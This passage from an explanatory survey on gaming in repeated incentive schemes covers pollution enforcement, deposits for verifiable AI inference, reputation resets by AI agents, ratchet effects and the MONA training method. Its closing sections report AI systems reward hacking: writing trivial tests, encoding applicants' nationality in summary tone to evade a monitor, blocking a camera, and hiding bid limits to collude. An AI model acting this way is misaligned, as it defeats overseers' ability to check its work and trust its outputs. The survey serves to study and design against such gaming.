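Cason and Gangadharan tested Harrington's model on 114 students at Purdue University. Each student made 61 decisions to comply or violate, across seven treatments with different compliance costs and return probabilities. After each round, the treatment had a 90% chance of continuing for another, so δ was 0.9 even for a perfectly patient student. The students knew this probability but not when each treatment would end.

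The table gives the share of decisions that were violations, with the model's prediction in brackets.

| Compliance cost | Return probability (u) | Violations while trusted | Violations while watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.9 | 17% (0%) | 15% (0%) |
| 100 | 0.9 | 83% (100%) | 18% (0%) |
| 100 | 0.1 | 73% (100%) | 22% (0%) |
| 200 | 0.9 | 89% (100%) | 37% (0%) |
| 200 | 0.1 | 86% (100%) | 49% (100%) |
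| 375 | 0.9 | 93% (100%) | 64% (100%) |
| 375 | 0.1 | 90% (100%) | 81% (100%) |

The students responded in the direction the model predicts, but far less sharply. At a cost of 200, making return unlikely should have moved watched students from never violating to always violating, but their violation rate rose only from 37% to 49%. The difference is statistically significant, and it grew somewhat as the students gained experience, to 29% against 47% in the last three treatments they faced.

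Cason and Gangadharan explain this with a model of noisy choice, in which people make mistakes but make costly mistakes less often. If U is the expected payoff of a policy, the chance that a student chooses it is

exp(U/μ) / (sum of exp(U/μ) over all the policies).

The student almost always picks the best policy when μ is close to zero and picks at random when μ is very large. Cason and Gangadharan leave out the policy of complying only while trusted, which is never best. They estimate a single μ of 976 for six treatments, excluding the one with a cost of 7.

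For a watched student with a cost of 200 and a low chance of return, never complying is worth 2,500 experimental dollars, complying only while watched is worth 2,263, and always complying is worth 2,000. The formula gives this student a 42% chance of violating. When return is likely, complying only while watched is worth 3,123, and the chance of violating falls to 29%. Both percentages are somewhat below the actual rates, but the predicted drop of 13 percentage points is close to the students' actual drop of 12.

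The students had little reason to be careful. At 1,500 experimental dollars to the US dollar, complying under closer scrutiny when they were unlikely to return to lighter scrutiny cost them an expected 16 cents. A factory manager deciding whether to run a filter has more at stake and may make fewer mistakes. The estimated μ also fell with practice, from 1,144 in the first four treatments to 747 in the last three. Cason and Gangadharan considered whether risk aversion, rather than mistakes, explained the students' compliance, but their estimate of risk aversion was zero.

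Noise also changes the overall violation rate. At a cost of 200, the model predicts more violations when return is unlikely, because the firm then gives up on complying. Across both groups, however, the students violated less when return was unlikely (58% of the time) than when it was likely (70%). Slow release kept them in the watched group for longer, and even students with little to gain by complying there did so about half the time. The totals also depend on which group each student happened to start in, so they don't show what would happen in the long run. Still, they suggest that slow release is less risky for a regulator than Harrington's model implies.

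A regulator that tries to save on inspections may get less compliance. Harrington's scheme with the fewest inspections checks firms under closer scrutiny just often enough that they slightly prefer to comply. Cason and Gangadharan calculate that firms in that position would comply only about half the time if their decisions were partly random.

### When the regulator does not know the costs

The experimenters knew exactly what complying cost each student, but real regulators have to guess. *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Raymond, 1999) shows that Harrington's results depend heavily on the assumptions that all firms are identical and that the regulator knows their costs.

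Closer scrutiny after a violation can fail when some firms have high compliance costs. In the example, suppose half the firms have a compliance cost of 200 and the other half 375, which is above the upper limit of 352.5. The high-cost firms violate until an inspector catches them, then keep violating in the watched group and never leave it. In the long run, the regulator spends nearly two thirds of its inspections on firms that never comply. Overall compliance falls to 15% of rounds, half the rate the regulator would expect if it believed every firm had a cost of 200.

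Even if the scheme works, it can waste money. Friesen cites Harford and Harrington's (1991) objection that two factories with identical costs will control their pollution by different amounts if one is trusted and the other is watched. The same total reduction in pollution would usually cost less if the two factories shared it.

There are other explanations for why firms comply when fines are low. Heyes and Rickman (1999), in *Regulatory dealing*, suggest that a regulator may overlook violations in one area in exchange for compliance in another. Suppose a firm has two plants, complying costs 15 at each, and the largest possible fine is 10 per plant. If the regulator fines every violation, the firm pays 20 and complies at neither plant. If the regulator offers to ignore one plant as long as the other complies, the firm pays 15 and accepts. The regulator gets compliance at one of the two plants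 without using the firm's compliance history.

Field data show that regulators do use violation history. Cason and Gangadharan cite Helland's study of American pulp and paper mills, where regulators inspected mills more often for one or two quarters after catching them in violation. They also cite Eckert's study of Canadian petroleum storage sites, where inspections deterred later violations only slightly.

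### Air pollution in the United States

In *Escalation of Scrutiny* (2020), the largest attempt to measure what escalation achieves, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer study how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the states enforce the Clean Air Act. A plant can be in compliance, a regular violator or a high priority violator. High priority status is for serious or repeated violations, and it brings more inspections and higher fines. They describe a Texas oil refinery that entered this status in 2011 after a closed valve caused a benzene leak. When the refinery had another small release in 2012, similar to earlier ones, the fine was twice as high. It left the status in 2013, after making two investments in controlling and monitoring its pollution.

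The data cover 107,705 plants in seven industrial sectors from 2007 to 2013, with more than 2.3 million quarterly observations. Plants complied in 95.6% of these observations. Regular violators invested in pollution control in 4.9% of quarters, and high priority violators did so in 17.5%.

These figures alone don't show that scrutiny causes investment, because high priority violators also have more to repair. Blundell and colleagues therefore build a model of a plant that looks ahead. They first estimate from the data how regulators treat plants with different histories, locations and industries. They then look for the costs of investment, inspections, fines and high priority status that would make the plants' actual investment decisions worthwhile, allowing these costs to differ between plants. Finally, they change the regulator's rules in the model and calculate what the same plants would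 do.

If regulators charged regular and high priority violators the same fines and collected the same total as now, pollution damage would rise by 164%. To keep damage at its current level with equal fines, they would have to collect 519% more in fines.

A two-period example in the paper's online appendix helps explain why the difference is so large. Suppose something breaks at a plant, and the plant can repair it between the first inspection and the second. A fine at the first inspection gives the plant no reason to make the repair, because it pays either way. Threatening to fine it at the second inspection if it hasn't made the repair does give it a reason, and a plant that makes the repair pays nothing. Under flat fines, plants also pay before they have had a chance to repair anything, so the regulator has to collect much more money to create the same incentive.

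Blundell and colleagues also reach a more favourable conclusion than Raymond about cases where the regulator does not know firms' costs. With escalating fines, plants that can invest cheaply may do so as regular violators, while plants with higher costs wait until they become high priority violators. The regulator does not need to know which plants are which. Harrington's scheme has only one watched group, so a firm never faces stronger pressure if the pressure there is too weak to make it comply.

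The study supports escalation more clearly than it supports Harrington's account of deliberate violation. In its model, violations happen by chance, and the plant decides only whether to invest in fixing them. The study therefore measures whether scrutiny leads to improvement after a violation, and provides little evidence on whether scrutiny deters deliberate ones.

The measure of investment is also indirect. Blundell and colleagues infer most investments from records in which regulators marked a violation as resolved. They also count any exit from high priority status as an investment, so by definition no plant leaves that status without investing. They checked this measure against Texas records of pollution control equipment. Among plants in both datasets, 45% of the inferred investments had a new device on record within four quarters. Some of the others may have been changes that the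 Texas records did not cover, but some may not have been investments at all.

The paper simulates the effect of ending escalation, because regulators did not end it during the period of the data. In the model in a 2019 version of the paper, which has slightly different headline figures, there would be nearly 23 times as many high priority violators without escalation, and regulators would have to carry out 120% more inspections. Making fines escalate more steeply than they already do would reduce pollution only slightly.

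## When does caring more about the future make gaming more attractive?

In most of the cases so far, caring more about the future made honesty more attractive. It made gaming more attractive mainly when gaming itself brought a lasting benefit, such as the manager's permanent pay rise or the level boost.

Patience can also favour gaming without any such benefit. A penalty may get smaller each time the agent incurs it, or the agent may be able to escape it. If the designer uses this year's score to set next year's threshold, a patient agent has a reason to keep its score down.

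### A penalty that shrinks

Suppose a customer pays a provider to answer questions with a large AI model. The provider can secretly use a smaller model that costs less to run. The answers look much the same, so the provider keeps a clean record and collects the full fee for a worse service.

Some services on the Ethereum blockchain use deposits to prevent this. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, analyse how well the deposits work. The provider puts up a deposit, S. The service reruns a random share q of the queries, and if the results show that the provider cheated, it takes a fraction α of whatever deposit is left. Using the smaller model saves the provider Δ in every round. Designers of such services usually check only that a single act of cheating doesn't pay:

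qαS ≥ Δ.

With Δ = 1, q = 0.01 and α = 0.2, a deposit of 500 just passes this test. A provider that cheats loses 100 about once in 100 rounds, so its average loss of 1 a round equals its saving. The first detection leaves a deposit of only 400, so the next one costs 80, an average of 0.8 a round. The saving is still 1 a round, so cheating is profitable from then on.

The one-shot deviation principle still holds, but the rounds now differ. The first act of cheating gains the provider nothing by itself, but the profitable step comes after the first detection, when the provider has less to lose.

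To find out how large the deposit must be, consider a provider that always cheats. It loses a fraction qα of its deposit per round on average, so after t rounds it can expect to have S(1 − qα)^t left. The expected penalty in that round is qα times this amount. Each discounted penalty is δ(1 − qα) times the one before, and together they come to

qαS/(1 − δ + δqα).

The savings do not shrink, and they add up to Δ/(1 − δ). Cheating stops being profitable when the penalties are at least as large as the savings, which means that

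qαS ≥ Δ(1 + δqα/(1 − δ)).

The term in brackets is the factor by which the one-round test understates the deposit.

| δ | Factor | Deposit needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 500 |
| 0.95 | 1.038 | 519 |
| 0.99 | 1.198 | 599 |
| 0.999 | 2.998 | 1,499 |

The factor grows without limit as δ approaches 1, because the savings continue forever but the service can take at most the deposit in total.

Solving for δ gives the critical discount factor:

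δ* = (qαS − Δ)/(qαS − Δ + qαΔ).

For a deposit of 600, this is about 0.99. This provider is honest below δ*, whereas the manager who faced an auditor was honest above it. They differ because the provider's losses from cheating come before its gains, as they do for the student who cheats to get into an advanced class. In the first round, the provider saves 1 by cheating and expects to lose 1.2. The saving exceeds the expected loss only after about 91 rounds, when the expected deposit has fallen to 500.

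A provider whose deposit is large enough never starts cheating, since the deposit stays the same as long as the provider is honest. But a false alarm could shrink the deposit enough to make cheating worthwhile. Suppose a provider with δ = 0.95 has a deposit of 519, and the service takes a fifth of it by mistake. The provider now has 415 at risk, and unless it tops up the deposit, it does better by cheating from then on.

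### How much larger the deposit has to be

Shang and colleagues treat each round as one day and measure patience mainly by how likely a provider is to stay. From records of providers leaving EigenLayer, the platform on which many of these services run, they estimate that 0.5% to 1.5% leave each day. Tying up capital costs providers up to 0.02% a day. Their formula multiplies the two effects, which gives a δ of about 0.985 to 0.995, but they use 0.92 to 0.98. With q and α as before, the required deposit is 2% to 10% above the one-round minimum for the range they use, and 13% to 40% above it for the range their estimates give.

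The result also depends on what counts as a round. If a provider answers 100 queries a day and the service can penalise each one separately, a daily δ of 0.95 becomes 0.9995 per query. The factor is then about 4.9 instead of 1.038.

Shang and colleagues also calculate that providers on three existing services, EigenAI, VeriLLM and Sertn AVS, could earn 1.5% to 8% more by cheating. This does not follow from their condition, because the figures come from a formula that holds only when the deposit is exactly at the one-round minimum. With q = 0.01, α = 0.2 and cheating that saves a quarter of the reward for a query, that minimum is 125 times the reward, and the corrected requirement at δ = 0.95 is about 130 times. But they calculate the profits using deposits of 1,000 to 10,000 times the reward, which are large enough that a provider with any δ in their range would lose money by cheating. The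 weakness of the one-round test follows from the algebra, but these figures are not evidence that the three services have it.

### Taking the whole deposit

The gap disappears if the service takes the whole deposit at the first detection and removes the provider. Suppose honest work earns 4 a round and cheating still saves 1. With q = 0.01, the one-round test requires a deposit of 100. For a provider that cheats until an audit catches it, the expected loss of the deposit then exactly equals the expected savings, but the provider also loses all the rewards it would have earned afterwards. Honesty is worth 4/(1 − δ) and cheating only 4/(1 − 0.99δ). These values are 80 and 67 at δ = 0.95, and 400 and 201 at δ = 0.99, so greater patience again favours honesty.

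Removing the provider matters as much as the size of the penalty, because a provider that lost its whole deposit but could continue without one would have nothing more to lose.

Removing a provider only when its deposit falls below some minimum works much less well. If the minimum is 10% of the initial deposit and each detection takes a fifth of the remaining deposit, the service removes a provider at the eleventh detection, after 1,100 rounds on average. Shang and colleagues point out that removal this far off has almost no weight at the discount factors they consider. A very patient provider would give it weight, but could avoid removal by cheating only until the tenth detection. Starting with a deposit of 600, it would save about 1,000 by then and lose 536 in penalties, then work honestly with the remaining 64.

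Services hesitate to take a provider's whole deposit and its place on the service because their audits are unreliable. The same AI model can give slightly different answers on different hardware, so an honest provider may fail an audit.

### Audits that respond to past behaviour

Shang and colleagues propose keeping partial penalties but making them depend on the provider's history. The service gives each provider a suspicion score, based on how far its answers and response times depart from what the service expects and on whether other providers give the same answers. It audits providers with higher scores more often, and takes a larger fraction of the deposit from those with bad records. A provider that wants to leave must keep part of its deposit at risk for another 200 rounds, so it cannot cheat heavily and then withdraw the money.

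In their suggested settings, the audit rate starts at 1%. Under their assumptions about the suspicion score, a provider that always cheats would eventually be audited in 23.5% of rounds and lose half its deposit at each audit, instead of a fifth. Its average loss per round would rise from 0.2% of the deposit to nearly 12%. With Δ = 1, a round of cheating would save more than it cost only if the deposit were below 9, compared with 500 under the original rule.

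Shang and colleagues used nine pairs of openly available models to measure how the suspicion score responds to cheating. In every pair, the score rose faster at low rates of cheating than at high ones, as their proof requires. However, they built the test questions from templates, and real customers' questions might give a weaker signal. The scheme would also fail if a cheaper model matched the expensive one on every signal.

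The proof covers only providers that cheat at a constant rate, a limitation it shares with Capitaine and colleagues' continuous testing. For providers that vary their behaviour, Shang and colleagues have only simulations. The simulated services audited at least 20% of rounds, far more than the 1% in the suggested settings. A provider that cheated at the most profitable constant rate earned about 6% more than an honest one under the new design, compared with 9% and 14% under two designs with fixed audit rates. Those runs deliberately started with a weak penalty of 10% of the deposit. With a 20% penalty the gain fell to about 3%, and with a 30% penalty it vanished. Confiscating the whole deposit left every kind of cheat more than 80% worse off than an honest provider, but it also ruined honest providers that failed an audit by mistake.

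### A penalty the agent can leave behind

A provider that has lost its deposit and reputation may be able to register again under a new name. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) study this problem for AI agents that sell services on blockchain marketplaces, where a new identity costs very little and need not be traceable to any person or company. An agent's reputation depends on its ratings and the length of its record, and customers entrust more business to agents with better reputations. In each round, the agent can work honestly for a fee or take part of the money customers have entrusted to it and start again with a poor reputation.

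A simplified example with invented numbers shows the effect of patience. A newcomer loses 1 a round for several rounds before customers trust it. It can then earn 2 a round honestly or cheat once for 15. An agent that cheats may be able to return as a newcomer in the next round.

| After taking the money | Stays out of the market | Builds trust, then takes the money | Builds trust, then stays honest |
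|---|---|---|---|
| It can never return | δ below 0.72 | δ from 0.72 to 0.87 | δ above 0.87 |
| It returns and rebuilds trust in five rounds | δ below 0.72 | δ from 0.72 to 0.95 | δ above 0.95 |
| It returns and rebuilds trust in four rounds | δ below 0.62 | δ above 0.62 | never |

(In the first row, a newcomer also needs five rounds to build trust.)

An agent with a δ of 0.6 stays out because the reward for building a reputation is too far away. With a δ of 0.8, the agent builds a reputation to exploit it. Raising δ therefore leads to gaming at first, and eliminates it only at still higher values, if at all.

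In the last row, no amount of patience makes the agent honest. A cycle of four rounds of building and one of taking brings in 15 − 4 = 11, or 2.2 a round, more than the honest fee of 2. If rebuilding takes five rounds, the cycle brings in only 10 over six rounds, or 1.67 a round, so a sufficiently patient agent prefers the fee. Returning under a new name makes a permanent penalty temporary. As with the auditor's penalty, patience cannot deter gaming if the penalty is too short.

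In Gatta and colleagues' model, a better reputation gives the agent more to lose by cheating, but it also gives the agent more to take. They work out which effect is stronger when reputations change so slowly that an agent that starts again remains almost unknown. The temptation to cheat grows with reputation if

(share of the business the agent can take) × (1 − δ) > fee,

where the fee is also a share of the business. In their main example, the agent can take 70% of the business or earn a fee of 6%, so temptation grows with reputation when δ is below about 0.914. At δ = 0.9, the agent stays honest until it handles about 45% of the largest possible volume of business, then takes the money. At δ = 0.95, it stays honest at any volume.

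Patience therefore has its usual effect on an agent that already has a good reputation: it makes the agent less likely to exploit that reputation. Gatta and colleagues also solve the model numerically for reputations that change faster, and find that agents with a higher δ still exploit their reputation in fewer situations.

They also find that having to start again under a new identity is often a harsher penalty than a bad rating under the old one. An agent that keeps its name also keeps its long record, which still attracts customers despite the bad rating. An agent forced to start again loses both the name and the record. A marketplace that records misconduct only as one more bad rating may therefore deter it less than one that excludes the agent and lets it return under a new identity.

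### What deposits and slow trust can do

A marketplace could also require a deposit proportional to the business an agent handles, and keep the deposit if the agent cheats. With the 70% share and the 6% fee, if δ is 0.9 and tying up the money costs the agent 3% a round, a deposit of 20% of the business is enough to stop temptation from growing with reputation, but 10% is too little.

Deposits can work less well for patient agents. An honest agent bears the cost of tying up its money every round, whereas a cheat loses the deposit once. If tying up one unit costs *a* per round, an agent that stays honest forever pays a discounted total of *a*/(1 − δ), which is more than the unit when *a* is greater than 1 − δ. That threshold is 5% a round at δ = 0.95 and 1% at δ = 0.99. Above that threshold, a larger deposit can make cheating more tempting for an agent that handles a lot of business.

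Gatta and colleagues show that, when reputations barely change, this is never enough to turn an honest agent into a cheat, provided the fee exceeds the cost of the deposit. A deposit that costs more than the fee might be enough, but they leave that case open. They also find that among agents that are always honest, larger deposits lead to worse service. Extra business is worth less to an agent that has to put up more money for it, so the agent tries less hard to attract it. A marketplace can reduce both problems by paying interest on deposits.

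Slower trust-building also deters agents from cheating and returning, as the example with four and five rounds shows, but it makes entry harder for honest newcomers. An agent that intends to stay honest needs a δ of at least 0.76 to find four rounds of losses worthwhile, and 0.80 for five.

### A threshold that rises with the score

So far the agent has wanted a high score, but it may want a lower one when the designer uses past scores to set future thresholds. Economists call this the ratchet effect, because the threshold moves up easily and rarely comes down. The standard example is a factory in a planned economy that exceeds its target and receives a higher one the next year. *The 'Ratchet Principle' and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) analyses how a producer weighs the reward for better performance now against more ambitious targets later.

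A small example, again with invented numbers, gives the condition. A factory earns a bonus of 1 for every unit it produces above its target, and the last few units take effort worth 0.3 each. With a fixed target, the factory would produce them. But suppose the planner closes a share g of the gap between the target and the latest output every year. With g = 0.5, an extra unit this year raises the target by 0.5 next year, 0.25 the year after, and so on, and each increase reduces the bonus by the same amount. Overall, the extra unit is worth

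1 − δg/(1 − δ + δg) = (1 − δ)/(1 − δ + δg).

An extra unit of output is worth 1 to a myopic factory, 0.33 to one with δ = 0.8 and 0.10 to one with δ = 0.95. Producing it takes effort of 0.3, so it is worthwhile only if δ is below 0.82. A more patient factory holds its output down, so the planner underestimates what it can produce.

This is gaming in reverse, because the factory keeps its score below its true capacity. The executives in Degeorge and colleagues' model either inflate their score or hold it down, depending on how far they are from the target.

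The planner could avoid the problem by promising never to use this year's output against the factory. But that promise is hard to keep, because a planner who learns that the factory can produce more will want to ask for more. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1985), in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, therefore study a planner who cannot commit to how the scheme will change. Firms that expect the planner to learn from their performance produce less to avoid more demanding schemes later.

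Laffont and Tirole (1988) examine the same difficulty over two periods, with an agent who knows their own ability and an employer who doesn't. The employer offers a new contract after seeing the first period's results, and the agent can accept it or leave. An able agent who performs well reveals that ability and can expect less generous terms. Able and less able agents therefore tend to behave alike in the first period, so the employer learns little about their ability from the results.

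There is experimental evidence that people respond to this incentive. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) observed substantial ratchet effects in an experiment with firms and workers, but these nearly disappeared when there was competition in the labour market, whether the market favoured firms or workers. A likely reason is that a firm cannot easily impose harsher terms on a worker who has shown high ability if another firm would offer better ones.

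The evidence for senior managers is less certain. *The Ratchet Effect* (Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer, 2020) uses a dynamic model to show that the tests in earlier studies can indicate a ratchet effect where none exists. A link between this year's performance and next year's target does not by itself show that managers held back.

### Delaying the response

A designer who cannot promise to ignore past scores may still be able to delay using them. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) develops this idea for a designer who sets a rule in every round, observes the agent's response and gradually learns which rule works best. The agent knows how the designer learns, so it may accept a worse result now to mislead the designer and get an easier rule later.

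A seller who doesn't know what a regular customer is willing to pay has this problem. Suppose the product is worth 0.6 to the customer and the seller asks for 0.5. The customer gives up 0.1 by refusing. But if the seller concludes that the price was too high and lowers it to 0.25, the customer saves 0.25 in every later round. At δ = 0.9, these savings are worth 2.25, so the customer refuses a price that a myopic customer would accept.

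Now suppose the seller ignores each response for D rounds. Whatever the customer does today can affect their payoff only from D rounds later. If a round can never be worth more than 1, the most they can gain is

δ^D + δ^(D+1) + δ^(D+2) + … = δ^D/(1 − δ).

At δ = 0.9 and D = 66, this is 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or just under 0.01. The customer still loses 0.1 by refusing a price of 0.5, so refusing is no longer worthwhile. Haghtalab and colleagues use a slightly more cautious formula for the delay, which gives 70 rounds.

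| δ | Rounds of delay that keep the influence below 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 66 |
| 0.95 | 149 |
| 0.99 | 917 |

The customer is now almost myopic. If the seller asks for 0.595, the customer gains only 0.005 by buying and might still refuse in the hope of a lower price later. The seller therefore has to treat each answer as slightly unreliable. A refusal at price p shows only that the customer values the product at no more than p + 0.01. A learning method that allows for errors of this size still works.

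Delay weakens the ratchet in the same way. With g = 0.5 and δ = 0.95, the factory gains only 0.10 from an extra unit if the target responds the next year. If the target responds seven years later, the gain is 0.33, which is just enough to justify the effort of 0.3. A planner who reviews output weekly could tolerate such a delay more easily than one who reviews it yearly, but the factory discounts less from week to week, so the delay has to cover more rounds.

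### What the delay costs

While the designer waits, it keeps using a rule that it might already know how to improve. Haghtalab and colleagues measure the loss as regret, the designer's total shortfall compared with the best fixed rule for a myopic agent.

The simplest way to build in a delay of D rounds is to run D separate copies of the same learning method in rotation. With a delay of 70, the first copy handles rounds 1, 71, 141 and so on, and on each turn it can use the response from its previous one. But each copy has to learn from scratch, so the regret can be up to 70 times that of a single copy.

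In many cases, the designer can do much better. The seller can test a new price once, then charge the best safe price so far while waiting to use the answer. Early on, when the seller knows little, each round of waiting is expensive. As the range of possible values narrows, the safe price gets closer to the customer's true value and waiting costs less. For a customer whose valuation never changes, the regret over N rounds then grows roughly as

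log N + log(1/(1 − δ))/(1 − δ).

The delay adds a fixed amount to the total regret rather than multiplying it. If the customer's valuation varies randomly from round to round, the effect is still additive, up to logarithmic factors.

For strategic classification, Haghtalab and colleagues use the separate copies. The original method's regret grows as N^(3/4). Each of the D copies handles N/D rounds, so together their regret grows as

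D × (N/D)^(3/4) = D^(1/4) × N^(3/4).

Because the method learns fastest at the start, 70 copies have only about 2.9 times the regret of one.

The designer needs to know δ to choose the delay. For pricing, and for a game in which a defender protects several targets against an attacker, Haghtalab and colleagues also give methods that don't require knowing δ. These methods run several versions with delays of 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on, and combine what the versions learn in a way that limits the harm from those whose delay is too short. This slows learning somewhat further.

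Delay removes the agent's reason to mislead the designer about the future, but the agent can still game the present rule. Haghtalab and colleagues treat this gaming as unavoidable because they compare the designer's performance with the best it could achieve against a myopic agent.

A designer who delays penalties along with thresholds would also lose the deterrent effect of future penalties. An agent with a δ of 0.9 gives almost no weight to a penalty that starts 66 rounds later. The designer therefore has to change thresholds slowly but respond quickly to gaming, which is difficult when both decisions depend on the same scores. Shang and colleagues' suspicion score, for example, takes about 35 rounds to move halfway to its new level after a provider starts cheating. A longer wait would reduce the provider's incentive to stay honest as well as its incentive to hide its behaviour from the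 score.

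## Do AI systems weigh gaming in this way?

A manager's discount factor measures how much the manager values next year relative to this year. For an AI system, three different quantities have similar names, and a single system can have a different value for each.

The first is the discount factor δ, a number that an engineer sets in the training formula. The second is the credit horizon, which is how far back training credits earlier actions for a later reward. An engineer can set δ to 1 and still divide training into episodes of a single action, so that no action is credited for later rewards. The third is the preference that the finished system shows when choosing between now and later.

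Researchers can measure the third, the discount factor δ, by asking models to choose between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones. Goli and Singh (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 hypothetical choices of this kind in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Preferences?* Both models were less patient than people, and their patience varied with the language of the question, which it would not do if δ were stable. Both models are now several generations old, and they had nothing at stake in the choices, so these answers are a poor guide to how an AI agent would act when its real record was at stake.

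How the operator runs the system matters too. Su treats δ as something the operator sets by letting an agent keep its memory, account and permissions. An agent that starts each session without them has no reputation to lose, however it was trained.

### Investing in a round that training ignores

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, ran an early test of whether a learner trained only on the current round's reward can still act to raise its reward in later rounds. The learner played a kind of prisoner's dilemma against its future self. One action lowered its reward in the current round and raised it in the next. A learner that counts only the current round should never choose that action.

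Q-learning, a standard method, failed the test in some runs. Learners inside a larger process that compared their results and copied the more successful ones also failed. That outer process rewarded whatever had paid off over many rounds, so the real credit horizon was longer than the δ of zero in the inner formula implied. Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that they no longer inherited the results of their own actions, fixed the problem in these tests.

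### Training one step at a time

Later work shortens the credit horizon on purpose. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method whose full name is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours actions that increase

reward now + δ × (reward next round) + δ² × (reward the round after) + …

MONA keeps the first term and replaces all the others with an overseer's opinion:

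reward now + approval.

A round of training goes as follows:

1. The system takes an action, such as writing a plan.
2. The overseer judges how useful that action looks for the rest of the task, without seeing how it turns out.
3. Training adds this approval to any immediate reward and adjusts the action on the sum alone.
4. The system takes its next action, which training treats as a separate episode. Nothing it earns there changes the earlier action.

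The system can still do work that takes many steps, but its foresight comes from the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the overseer's approval equals the future reward an ideal agent would earn, MONA finds the best possible policy. Real overseers foresee less than that, so the system misses schemes they would not have thought of, as well as good ideas they can't recognise.

The target is gaming that needs at least two steps, none of which is enough by itself. As with a student who cheats to get into an advanced class, the benefit comes later, so this gaming appeals only to an agent that takes later rounds into account.

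### Easy tests, coded summaries and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both methods the same feedback within each.

In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to solve it. The tests earned a reward for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole problem. The code earned a reward for passing those tests. After about 500 training steps, the model under ordinary training wrote the same trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only a list already in order, then submitted code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model sorted the list. It earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests that neither model saw.

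(The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, to leave training something to improve. They think this affected what it tried in ways that are hard to trace.)

The second environment involved loans. The model summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan after reading only its own summary. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. With 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignored nationality could average at most

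0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

The MONA model reached roughly that score. The ordinarily trained model exceeded it, although a monitor that penalised references to nationality found almost nothing. That model had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers switched only the nationality, its performance collapsed, while the MONA model's did not change.

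The gain from the second step explains why the model passed on the nationality, but it probably did so in code because of an older habit. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so that the monitor rewarded references to nationality, and the model still hid them. They suspect that it was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

The third environment was a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 per move. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, so the agent was supposed to deliver one box. The agent could instead block the camera with a box and then push both into the hole. If the honest route takes 6 moves and the blocked-camera route takes 20, the agent earns 0.94 for the first and 1.80 for the second.

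Here the researchers could vary the horizon one move at a time. With accurate approval, an agent that looked only one move ahead delivered a single box and did not block the camera. As the horizon grew, the agent blocked the camera from more and more starting positions. When the approval was noisy, very short horizons often left the task unfinished and long ones led to gaming, but some horizon in between gave good results without gaming. When blocking the camera took two or three boxes, the agent could look further ahead before it started gaming. A designer who doesn't know how many steps the easiest scheme takes can't determine the safe horizon from these results.

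In another run, the researchers started a neural network from a policy that always blocked the camera. MONA trained it to stop about as quickly as it taught the intended behaviour from scratch. This suggests that MONA changes the agent's incentives, as well as making it less likely to find the scheme by chance.

Long horizons do not always produce gaming. In a fourth environment, which the researchers left out of their main results, two models bid against each other in a series of auctions. Ordinary training should have taught the models to take turns winning at very low prices. The models tried several ways of doing this, including hiding their price limits in the digits of their bids, but never settled on one. The researchers attribute this failure to the training set-up.

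These experiments show that the credit horizon affects which kinds of gaming training reinforces, but they give less evidence about how the finished model chooses its actions. The researchers used an algorithm that calculates the best plan, so the agent in the grid did compare possible futures. A language model that writes the same test ten times may be planning its next step, or it may be repeating something that was rewarded before.

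### Why a cut-off differs from a low discount factor

MONA's horizon is a single step, but Farquhar and colleagues also describe versions that count rewards up to a fixed number of steps ahead and ignore everything later. This differs from lowering δ, which still gives later rewards some weight unless δ is zero.

Suppose a scheme means losing 1 now for a gain ten rounds later. At δ = 0.5, a gain of 500 is worth 0.49 today, so the scheme isn't worthwhile, but a gain of 2,000 is worth 1.95, so it is. As long as δ is above zero, a large enough gain makes the scheme worthwhile, however long the delay. If the agent instead ignores everything after five rounds, no gain at round ten can make it worthwhile.

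The cut-off also interferes less with ordinary planning than discounting does. At δ = 0.5, a reward three rounds away keeps an eighth of its value, but a five-round window can preserve all of it. An engineer who relies on δ alone to suppress a distant scheme must also suppress much useful planning.

Rewards beyond the cut-off can still influence an action indirectly. If each action counts the rewards of two rounds, a reward in round 3 has no direct influence on the action in round 1, but it does influence the action in round 2, which helps determine what the round 1 action earns. Farquhar and colleagues expect this indirect effect to be milder than full planning but can't say exactly what it will do. They also construct a case in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91, so longer horizons don't always bring higher rewards.

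### Gaming within a single step

MONA does not prevent gaming that is rewarded immediately. For example, the model in the programming task could write code that recognises each test and prints the expected answer, and a chatbot can tell users what they want to hear. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such gaming is usually easier to spot, and advise making each step the largest unit that the overseer can judge accurately.

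A short horizon may even make this kind of gaming harder to deter. An agent trained with MONA has no incentive to pursue schemes that benefit it only later, but later losses don't deter it either, unless the overseer foresees them and withholds approval.

The approval must also remain a forecast. In one version of the loan task, the researchers based it on the actual result when a second, fixed model read the summary and made the decision. The approval now reflected the result of the next step, so the first model went back to encoding nationality, even though its training still covered only one step at a time. Even when the approval is a forecast, the system can still gain by fooling the person who makes it.

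### Merchants with a reputation to lose

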